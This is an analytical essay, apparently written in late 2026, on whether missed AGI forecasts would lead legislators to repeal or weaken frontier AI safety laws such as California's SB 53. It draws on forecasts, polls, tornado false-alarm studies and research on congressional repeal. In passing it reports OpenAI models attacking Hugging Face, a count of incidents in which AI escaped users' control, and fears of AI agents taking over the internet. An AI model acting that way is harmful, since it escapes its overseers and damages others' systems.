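METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This unevenness is a large part of why people can look at the same models and disagree about AGI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes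 METR's chart as a Rorschach test, which optimists take as a sign that AGI is close and safety advocates as a sign of looming disaster.

Even a forecast of a single number can be hard to grade, and AGI is a far vaguer target. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so it's not obvious whether Cotra was right in January or in March.

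The evidence behind the AI Futures Project's November change is even harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

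Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's finding and then doubted it. Tadepalli objects that AI could automate AI research without quickly becoming expert at everything else, because other fields may lack the data to train on. Anthropic has also probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speedup. Tadepalli also distrusts staff polls that reported speedups of up to 12 times, and calculates that even at seven times, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was 40 percent of headcount, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

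Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 times those OpenAI sees in its own research and 41 times those Google sees. This serious gap suggests that tidy test problems make models look more capable than they are. The comparison doesn't show what is happening at Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind.

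Company leaders mostly expect AGI soon, though not all by the end of 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg in November. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. Hassabis requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same month its president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra, a model the company had already built, might count as AGI.

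AGI may have arrived in 2026 by one standard, but by another it could still not exist in 2029, and no one at these companies would have been far wrong in their forecasts.

### Three versions of January 2028

Suppose first that companies run AI research with hardly any human researchers, AI systems do most office work as well as the staff, and nearly everyone accepts that AGI is here. Nobody could then call the predicted date a false alarm, and legislators would be more likely to ask whether laws built around reporting and published safety plans were strong enough. But if AGI arrived without a catastrophe, opponents could still ridicule the laws by arguing that the forecasters had been wrong about the danger, even though they were right about the technology. That would be a more relevant criticism than a missed date, because the laws are meant to prevent catastrophes.

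In the second version, people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Models finish months of programming work but make poor decisions about what to work on. One company announces AGI, a rival disputes the claim, and prominent scientists are divided. Based on evidence from late 2026, this version looks the most likely of the three, because it only requires current trends to continue and people to keep using different definitions of AGI.

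The forecasts would be hard to refute after 2027. An opponent would have to choose a definition of AGI, show that the forecaster had used the same one, and show that the forecaster had been confident enough for a miss to matter. The most relevant evidence might also be inside the companies. Anthropic, for example, has a written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", and told investors in its stock market filing that it might soon meet it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's report as evidence that the company has already crossed it. That question remains unsettled despite a written threshold and months of access to internal data, so a television debate about AGI is unlikely to settle much.

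But the same confusion would make it easy to claim that the forecasts had been proved wrong. No official body will rule on whether AGI has arrived, so an opponent can pair the boldest forecast with the strictest definition and quote both accurately. A senator could ask where Anthropic's "country of geniuses" is, and everyday experience would support the senator's point. Valentine's proposed test for 2028 was whether things still felt much as they did in mid-2025, and a programmer and a nurse might answer that very differently.

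Supporters of the laws could do the same with a looser definition. Nobody has measured this, but it seems likely that most people would then believe whatever suited their existing view of the laws, and that the passing of the predicted date would change few votes. A company that had told investors it had built AGI would also find it hard to tell legislators that powerful AI was too far off to regulate.

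In the third version, time horizons stop growing, the models of late 2027 are barely better than those of 2026, and the companies push back their own targets. Such a stall would discredit the forecasters far more than a missed date alone, because it would also make AGI less likely in 2028 and 2029. Someone who had given AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the predicted date couldn't defend the forecast just by pointing out that they had thought it more likely not to. Opponents would have their best chance to postpone or narrow the laws, and wavering legislators would have an excuse to let them. But the models of 2026 would still exist, with whatever ability they have to help someone break into a computer network.

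AGI could also clearly fail to arrive because governments or companies had chosen to slow down. The forecasters would then say, correctly, that their forecasts had assumed no such slowdown. Opponents would reply that AGI had never been close. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the slowdown.

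## How do opponents of AI regulation use missed AGI dates, and does it work?

Opponents of AI regulation have used missed AGI dates mostly to argue against new rules, so far with little success. California passed SB 53 the month after White House advisers announced that the warnings had been wrong, and Illinois passed a stricter law nine months after the announcement. But 2027 hasn't started yet, so opponents have had to rely on a disappointing product, a revised forecast and the failed prophecies of other movements. They will have stronger evidence if 2028 begins without AGI.

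### The GPT-5 letdown

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had boasted that GPT-5 felt like a PhD-level expert in every topic, and many people expected a big step toward AGI. The model came out in August 2025 with excellent test scores, but many users felt it was a step backward in everyday use, according to journalist Garrison Lovely's website, Obsolete.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, responded on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Opponents of regulation use "Doomer" for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to Saturday, August 9, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full.

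Sacks was arguing against the prediction that one company's model would reach AGI first, improve itself and leave every rival behind. He wrote that the leading models had similar scores and the companies kept overtaking one another. This is a fair point against that prediction, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because five evenly matched companies could reach it in 2027 or in 2040. Sacks also admitted that the situation could change.

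The post named no law or bill. Sacks wanted vigorous competition between American companies and more open-source models, and feared that an alliance of corporate and state power would turn safety work into censorship. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and "effectively proven wrong". Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would adopt the story of a slowdown and find it less urgent to prepare for transformative AI.

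### The AI 2027 authors move their dates

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and that he now usually said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Vice President JD Vance had already mentioned the scenario by then. Krishnan noticed the new date and was furious at having been misled, according to Marcus.

More coverage followed when the team published a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project replied that its members had never been confident about 2027. It accepted a little of the blame for the confusion because it hadn't displayed its earlier median forecasts prominently.

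Critics could have found a better argument in the group's own records than the one they used. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, so for about two years he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. But the same records show a median of roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. Over eight years, he has moved his forecast earlier by decades and later by only a few years.

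People who say a forecast has failed before its date are also making a forecast. Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If it does arrive by then, supporters of regulation will be able to quote old posts that said it wouldn't.

### Failed prophecies from elsewhere

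By September 2026 it was harder to argue that AI was moving slowly. OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in protest at the risks. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman supported it. Opponents of regulation responded by citing predictions in other fields that had missed their dates.

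ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that on September 14 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A week later he said the warnings came from "the same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in twelve years, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He wanted no new regulation and said the Justice Department could step in if necessary.

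In 2025 Sacks had said the doomers were mistaken, but by this time he was accusing them of bad faith. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he had described AI alarm as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election. This accusation is more flexible because it doesn't depend on anyone having missed a date.

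Two writers at the R Street Institute opposed AI regulation for different reasons. On September 21, Marc Hyden compared AI fears to the Mayan prophecy and to a doomsday date of 2023 that he attributed to the climate activist Greta Thunberg. He wanted companies to regulate themselves. In the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), published three days earlier, Steven Greenhut argued that legislatures that struggle to modernize a motor vehicle department's computers can't control systems that even their creators don't understand. That objection doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Greenhut didn't deny that something was going wrong, and cited a British research group's count of 1,664 real-world incidents in 2026 in which AI escaped its users' control.

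Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, proposed relying mainly on existing laws, modified for each sector where necessary. Lind claimed support from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. But in the post that Lind quotes, Khan also says the country "can and must pursue any new efforts" while enforcing existing laws, so her post is weak support for opposing new ones.

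These writers mostly attacked rules that didn't exist yet, such as Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Greenhut also attacked some laws California had just enacted, but those were about chatbots and children. Such mockery could stop the next frontier AI law without affecting the ones already in force.

The warnings of September 2026 also created new dates to miss. Coxon said things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest. Both warnings were only about what could happen, but few people will remember that, as with the AGI forecasts.

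### Critics who want more regulation

Gary Marcus wants AI regulated, although opponents of regulation often present him as an ally because he has ridiculed short timelines for years. In the essay where he worries about people ignoring a true alarm, he says society should work much harder on AI safety and that even 10 or 20 years would not be much time.

Marcus complains that exaggerated forecasts gave AI companies free publicity, made governments covet the technology, and drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography. His opinion of the models themselves looks weaker now. In 2025 he struggled to find any field in which they truly worked without human help, but by late 2026 METR was measuring their success on tasks that take people more than a day of work. His political complaint doesn't depend on that opinion, because even a nearly correct forecast of AGI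 could have helped the companies racing to build it.

Other critics on this side object that the proposed laws don't match the warnings. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, passed in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It argues that Amodei's plan to begin with transparency and add binding rules later is therefore too slow for someone who expects powerful AI in one or two years.

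A missed date would therefore split the critics. Opponents like Hyden would say the laws were unnecessary, while Marcus would say they should have dealt with the harms of existing systems all along. Legislators who agreed with Marcus might well keep SB 53 and add to it.

### The replies

*The AI doomers feel undeterred* (MIT Technology Review, December 2025) draws on Garrison Lovely's interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most had moved their timelines slightly later in the past year, and none of the prominent ones had given up the cause. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was relieved to have more time. Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". According to Obsolete, Helen Toner said that AGI would matter enormously even if it were possible only at some point in the next 30 years.

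The interviewees' main reply was that their case had never depended on AGI being imminent. That is a good defense of laws like SB 53, whose findings give no date, but a weaker one for anyone who used a date to create urgency. A campaigner who says in 2026 that there is hardly any time left will find it hard to convince the same audience in 2028 that the date never mattered.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, responded to the charge of bad faith in October 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Several people have quit AI companies to speak out, and at least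 two of them, Kokotajlo and Coxon, risked losing company stock worth millions of dollars.

This is strong evidence that the worry is sincere and didn't start as marketing. It doesn't prove that the worry is correct, since sincere experts can share the same mistake. It also doesn't rebut Hyden, who mocked the prediction without questioning the motive behind it.

The best answer to Hyden is arithmetic. One of Coxon's colleagues put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Suppose it is exactly 10 percent, spread evenly over the ten years. This researcher would then be about 99 percent confident that any one year will pass without the catastrophe. Suppose also that a reader trusts the researcher and a complete skeptic, who puts the risk at zero, equally. After one year without the catastrophe, the reader should still place 49.7 percent of that trust in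 the researcher. After ten such years, the reader should still place 47 percent there.

An uneventful 2027 would therefore be almost no evidence against a warning of this kind. The early years are even weaker evidence if the risk grows as AI improves. This is also a political problem for the people giving the warning, because voters will never learn from experience whether they were right and will have to trust or distrust experts on other grounds. Bolder warnings are easier to test. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo sees about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone, an estimate that would be very hard to defend if AGI arrived and many safe years followed.

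### What legislatures did next

Ridicule does not seem to have quickly slowed legislatures after August 2025. California passed SB 53 in September, but the bill had been under discussion for months and a post on X had little time to stop it. Illinois is a better test because its legislators voted in May 2026, after both the GPT-5 letdown and the stories about later AGI dates. They passed the strictest of the three state laws by a huge margin.

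The episodes may have mattered more in Washington. Senator Rounds proposed an AGI steering committee before GPT-5 came out, and Congress removed "AGI" from the committee's name in the final law, which passed after the release. Disappointment with the model may have contributed to the change, or Congress may just have wanted the committee to cover a broader subject.

The White House, however, took its position before any date had slipped. ABC News reports that Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 was released. Sacks and Krishnan gave the administration a new reason for a position it already held. In June 2026, after both episodes, Trump issued a fuller AI order of his own.

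Meanwhile, some members of Congress were drafting rules stricter than any state's. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a proposal under which outside auditors would judge whether a company was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. In exchange, the federal government would override state laws for three years. If the proposal became law, SB 53 could lose its force because Congress wanted stronger regulation, not because AGI had missed a predicted date.

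### Polls and the midterms

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and opponents of regulation haven't changed that. Fox News found this among registered voters in January, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found it among Americans in February, and YouGov (2026) found it again in May. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports the same result from a poll that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC conducted before the midterms.

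| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The questions differ, so small changes between rows mean little. For example, Fox News asked about the use of AI, and Pew let people say they weren't sure.

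About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competition with China. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The poll appeared less than a month after the "hoax" posts, which had evidently persuaded few people. Concern was also similar across parties in a YouGov poll from around the start of June, in which 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly.

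Krishnan's argument depends on people believing that AI has fallen short of expectations. But in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Most people had probably never heard of Kokotajlo's median forecast and were comparing AI with their own expectations.

Some polling results favor opponents of regulation. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, slightly more than chose state governments or Congress, so Hyden's proposal of self-regulation has some support. In the January poll, 63 percent of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. That figure has barely changed since 2023, so the GPT-5 letdown can't explain it.

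Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few races apart from some local ones. It found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring safety did well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

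These election results did not help opponents who had hoped that missed AGI dates would make AI safety a losing issue. But voters were choosing between parties, nobody asked them about AGI forecasts, and the AI issues they heard about were mostly local and immediate.

These events show only that early ridicule did not stop several laws from passing or turn the public against regulation. We can't tell from them how much further legislatures might have gone without the ridicule. AI also kept improving and causing incidents during these months, which would have hidden any damage to the forecasters' credibility. Most importantly, these events are little guide to what would happen in a year when the predicted date has actually passed and progress has stalled.

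### What happens after false alarms

Researchers have studied the false-alarm effect most carefully in weather warnings, where false alarms are common enough to count. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether they hurt more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences.

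A rise of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms, roughly a typical difference between areas, increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. Simmons and Sutter inferred that people in those areas were slower to take shelter, but they had data only on casualties, not on how people responded to warnings.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents said they took protective action. Residents didn't know how often their local tornado warnings were wrong, and generally thought them more accurate than they were. Oddly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. What people report in a survey may differ from what they do, so these results don't refute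 the casualty figures. But they cast doubt on the idea that people keep track of false alarms and stop responding after too many. Many people still take shelter even though about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Hurricanes are a closer comparison to AGI, because the warnings are rarer and responding takes more effort. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied two storms that threatened the Carolinas about eight weeks apart in 1996. Officials told people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. In later surveys, few residents said that the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha had affected their decision about Fran. They had paid more attention to the storm and their own circumstances. It probably helped that the hurricanes were real and did their damage one state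 away. If AGI arrived three years late, the forecast would be wrong in a similar way, while a long stall would be more like a storm that never formed.

These households have to decide again at every tornado warning, but a law stays in force until somebody changes it. In that way a law is like a storm shelter, which a family doesn't usually demolish after a false alarm, even if they ignore the next siren. By that comparison, a missed AGI date would threaten the next bill more than it would threaten SB 53.

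Legislators may also be less forgiving of false alarms than households are. Residents of the Southeast didn't know their county's record of false alarms because nobody had a reason to keep reminding them. A legislator considering an AI bill in 2028 would hear from lobbyists whose clients would save money if the bill failed, and those lobbyists would be ready to cite every missed AGI date.

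## Why are laws repealed, and how often?

Congress rarely repeals a major law, and the strongest predictors of repeal are partisan. A law is most at risk when a united party takes power after many years in the minority. The main studies don't show that failed predictions lead to repeal, but none of them measured whether the predictions behind a law came true. Amendments pass more easily than repeals, so they are probably the bigger danger to a frontier AI law.

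### How often it happens

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They searched newspapers and reference works, so they would have caught famous reversals, such as the end of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s, and missed quiet ones. The count also leaves out the major laws that Congress could have repealed but didn't, so it doesn't give the share of major laws that were repealed.

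Measuring a repeal rate requires following each law from the day it passed. Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, did this for landmark laws from 1951 to 2006, recording when Congress formally repealed at least one provision. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the risk of such a repeal rose for the first ten years of a law's life to a peak of about 13 percent per Congress, then fell to perhaps 3 percent after 40 years.

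A law can lose a provision and still largely survive. In 2010 Ragusa applied the same model to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* reports a 52 to 69 percent chance that a single Congress would repeal at least part of it, depending on who controlled the government. Ragusa attributed these high figures mostly to the law's size, which he guessed was 1,300 provisions. One likely candidate for repeal was a rule about business tax forms that some Democrats also wanted to drop. According to the publisher's summary of Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, *Congress in Reverse*, Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the law and won full control of the government in 2017, but failed to repeal most of it.

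*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic program that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. According to the political scientist Eric Patashnik, who summarized the result in a Niskanen Center interview, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or "mutating" in each of its first ten years. Mutating means that Congress restructures the program or merges it into something else.

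All these figures are for laws passed by Congress, whereas SB 53 is a short state law that mostly imposes duties rather than spending money. It has far fewer provisions to lose than a landmark federal law, but it also pays no benefits that would give voters a reason to defend it. The research is also fairly new. Patashnik and Zelizer attribute this to political scientists specializing separately in Congress, the presidency or elections, so that few of them followed a policy after it became law.

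### What the rates mean over several years

If a law has the same chance *h* of repeal every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. With a 2 percent chance of repeal each year, a law's chance of lasting five years is 0.98^5, or about 90 percent. With a 5 percent chance, it is about 77 percent.

Ragusa's repeal rates each cover a two-year Congress. A 13 percent risk per Congress leaves a law with an 87 percent chance of surviving both years. The square root of 0.87 is about 0.933, so the yearly risk is about 6.7 percent.

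| What could happen | Yearly risk | Chance of avoiding it for 5 years | For 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: repeal at a low rate | 2% | 90% | 82% |
| Illustration: repeal at a higher rate | 5% | 77% | 60% |
| A young federal program ends or mutates | 4–5% | 77–82% | 60–66% |
| A landmark law loses a provision, at peak risk | 6.7% | 71% | 50% |
| A landmark law loses a provision, after 40 years | 1.5% | 93% | 86% |

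The fourth row overstates the risk of repeal for a new law, because it applies the peak risk to every year, while the real risk takes a decade to reach that peak.

The formula also helps with the worry about 2027. When the risk changes from year to year, a law's chance of lasting is the product of its chances of surviving each year. Suppose a law's risk of repeal is normally 2 percent a year, but rises to 10 percent in 2028 because AGI hasn't arrived and opponents use that to argue for repeal. Its chance of lasting the five years from 2027 through 2031 would be 0.98^4 × 0.90, or about 83 percent, instead of 90. If the risk were 10 percent in all five years, the chance would fall to 59 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a missed date would greatly reduce a law's chance of survival only if it gave opponents a lasting advantage.

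SB 53 will be just over two years old when 2028 begins. If its risk of repeal follows the same curve as that of landmark federal laws, it will still be rising then and will peak around 2035. A missed AGI date in 2028 would therefore come before that peak, but opponents who failed to repeal the law then would have plenty of time to try again.

*Political Learning from Rare Events*, by Carpenter and Lewis, offers an explanation, based on government agencies, for why the risk of repeal would rise before it falls. In their mathematical model, politicians end an agency only after they have learned enough about it, so a new agency is fairly safe at first and becomes more vulnerable as they learn more. The conventional view was that an agency simply gets safer as it ages.

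This is probably the best theoretical support for the worry that AI safety laws will be repealed if AGI does not arrive on the predicted date. In this theory, politicians respond to what they learn, and they would learn something from a missed forecast. But they would learn about the forecasters, and only indirectly about the law. They should learn more about the law itself from California's yearly incident reports.

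### Party turnover

Ragusa and Birkhead tested what makes repeal more likely using a survival model, a statistical method also used to study how long patients live. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* summarizes the results. The two conditions that mattered most were the majority party's unity and its recent rise to power after a long time in the minority. Each condition strengthened the other's effect. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades in the minority, an increase of one standard deviation in party unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal. More unity made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous ten years.

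Ragusa points out in *Undoing Past Policies* that a party long out of power has a backlog of laws it dislikes. For example, the Republican congresses of the late 1990s repealed the national speed limit and much of Glass-Steagall, the Depression-era law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

Repealing a law is hard. Legislators writing a new law can trade favors and adjust the details until they have a majority, but in a repeal vote they can only keep the law or return to the situation before it. The party that passed the law will also defend it to protect its own reputation. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted 60 years of bills into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

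Ragusa's most relevant finding for AI laws is that there is "little evidence" that genuine attempts to fix bad policy explain repeals. Ragusa treats legislators' claims to be doing so as empty talk. If Congress seldom repeals a law because it works badly, it is presumably even less likely to repeal one because a forecast was wrong. On this view, opponents would say "AGI never came" to justify a repeal they already had the votes to pass.

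Studies of federal spending reach similar conclusions. For *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, Kasdin and McCann (2022) surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, then examined budget data and the government's own ratings of its programs. They found that the president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress both influenced which programs ended.

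Wartime laws are an important exception. LegBranch reports that Congress often repeals them soon after the war ends, which shows that legislators can repeal a law once the reason for it has disappeared. This is the closest case in the research to a law whose premise has failed. But the end of a war is obvious and removes the need for the law, while a missed AGI date may not be obvious or remove the need for AI safety laws. A long stall in AI progress would be more like the end of a war.

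Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier AI laws. The conditions of 1995 would recur only if Republicans won these legislatures and united against the laws, which looks very unlikely by 2028. Ragusa's study of landmark laws found that the risk of repeal is about a fifth lower while the party that passed a law still controls at least one chamber.

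### Division when the law passes

The politics at the time a law passes can affect it for decades. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend a significant law soon after passage if different parties had controlled Congress and the presidency when it passed, or if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically. A strong, unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it, while a divided one tends to produce a bargain that later legislators reopen. Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2014), in *Stepping on Congress*, found that the same two conditions make courts more likely to interpret the law.

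Ragusa found the reverse for repeal. Laws passed under divided control were harder to repeal, though this became visible only after many years. Both results could be right. A compromise may leave unresolved issues that invite changes, but if both parties voted for it, neither has much reason to repeal it.

These findings are fairly favorable for the three state laws, since each passed under single-party control and the Illinois law also had Republican sponsors. A federal law passed in 2027 would start from a weaker position because it would need a Democratic Congress and President Trump's signature. By these findings, it would be more likely than usual to face early amendments and court cases, but less likely to be repealed outright. An amendment could gut the law with little notice, for instance by raising the computing threshold until hardly any model met it.

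Intense national campaigns for repeal are rare. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies only three major ones on domestic policy since 1900: against Prohibition, against the Affordable Care Act, and against a clause on union membership in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Only the campaign against Prohibition has succeeded. The parties' platforms called for several dozen other repeals, most of them now forgotten. All three campaigns drew on a bitter divide between urban and rural states. So far AI doesn't divide Americans in this way, at least by party, as YouGov's polling on the pace of AI showed. But repealing reporting rules for a few companies would hardly require a national campaign, and a few lobbyists might be enough.

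### Who would defend an AI law?

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes who has a stake in the policy and what companies invest in. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their routes and fleets around open competition, and some older airlines that might have wanted the former rules back went bankrupt. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, but it created no organized group to keep such breaks out, and Congress gradually added new ones.

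Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) describes the opposite effect, in which a policy provokes opposition. Backlash is more likely when a law imposes clear costs on groups that are already organized. The public may gain more in total than those groups lose, but each person gains too little to fight for the law.

Having a constituency that benefits from a law helps protect it but does not guarantee its survival. Ragusa expected the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to be hard to remove, partly because 18 House Republicans whose districts benefited had asked their leaders not to end the tax credits prematurely. In July 2025 Congress cut many of those credits short, though it did not repeal the whole act.

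Frontier AI laws look vulnerable to repeal under this theory. The public benefits from a lower chance of disaster but will never know if the law prevented one, while the costs fall on a handful of very large companies with money for lobbyists. But those costs are low, which helps the laws survive. California's maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Each company's political influence is limited, and it may prefer to use that influence on electricity supply or copyright.

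Some groups could grow into a constituency:

- Auditors have the most direct stake, because of the Illinois audit requirement. But it starts only in 2028, so if AGI has just missed its date, the auditors will have almost no business to protect yet. They will also have very few clients.
- Safety staff gain influence inside their companies when the law requires their work. They make awkward lobbyists, however, since their employers may want the law gone.
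- Companies that have already paid for compliance would save little from repeal, and it would free less careful rivals from the same costs. They might still support a federal law that replaced the state ones, so they are better friends of regulation in general than of SB 53.
- State officials, such as those in New York's new AI office, will have jobs that depend on the law.

None of these groups is strong enough yet to stop a determined effort to repeal a law. For the next few years, the state laws' survival will probably depend more on how little their opponents would gain from repeal. Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers would lack this protection because it would impose huge costs on builders, chipmakers and cloud companies from the first day. Patashnik's theory therefore predicts a fierce backlash whether or not the forecasts in the proposal's findings came true.

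A missed date could weaken even the modest laws without changing any legislator's mind. Maltzman's research project for the National Science Foundation, described on the grants database Grantome, started from the idea that companies won't invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to rescind or revise. In Patashnik's theory, such investment helps keep a law alive. If AI companies came to doubt during 2027 that the state laws would outlast the forecasts, they might hire fewer safety staff and do only the minimum the law requires. The laws would then enter 2028 with fewer defenders, so the companies' doubts would have made repeal more likely.

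## What happened to laws passed for the year 2000 problem and for emergencies?

In four well-known American cases, no legislature repealed an emergency law simply because a forecast had failed. Congress let its two year 2000 laws expire on schedule, and it kept renewing part of the Patriot Act long after the emergency had faded. The 1976 swine flu program collapsed, but by then the vaccine had injured people. The strongest backlash of the four followed Covid, which was a real disaster.

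### The year 2000 laws

Early programmers often stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. *Distributing liability* (Mulvin, 2020) quotes a 1998 prediction that "spectacular breakdowns" were highly likely in everything from military command systems to tax computations.

The U.S. Congress passed two laws in response to the year 2000 problem. One, the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), begins with a finding that the problem could incapacitate essential systems around the world. Companies feared being sued if they shared what they knew, so the act limited the use of their disclosures as evidence against them. Until July 2001, it also let competitors cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law.

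The U.S. Congress' *Y2K Act* (1999) also forecast a "substantial likelihood" of many lawsuits, a lot of them flimsy. Gartner, a research firm, had predicted that damage claims could reach $1 trillion. The act gave companies 90 days to fix a failure before facing a lawsuit, capped punitive damages against small firms, and generally made each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. It covered failures that occurred before January 1, 2003.

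Business groups had wanted limits on lawsuits for years, and according to Mulvin, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce drafted the demands behind the act. Trial lawyers and consumer advocates opposed it, and President Clinton threatened to veto it before signing it. Many of the act's supporters would probably have wanted such a law whatever they thought of the computer problem.

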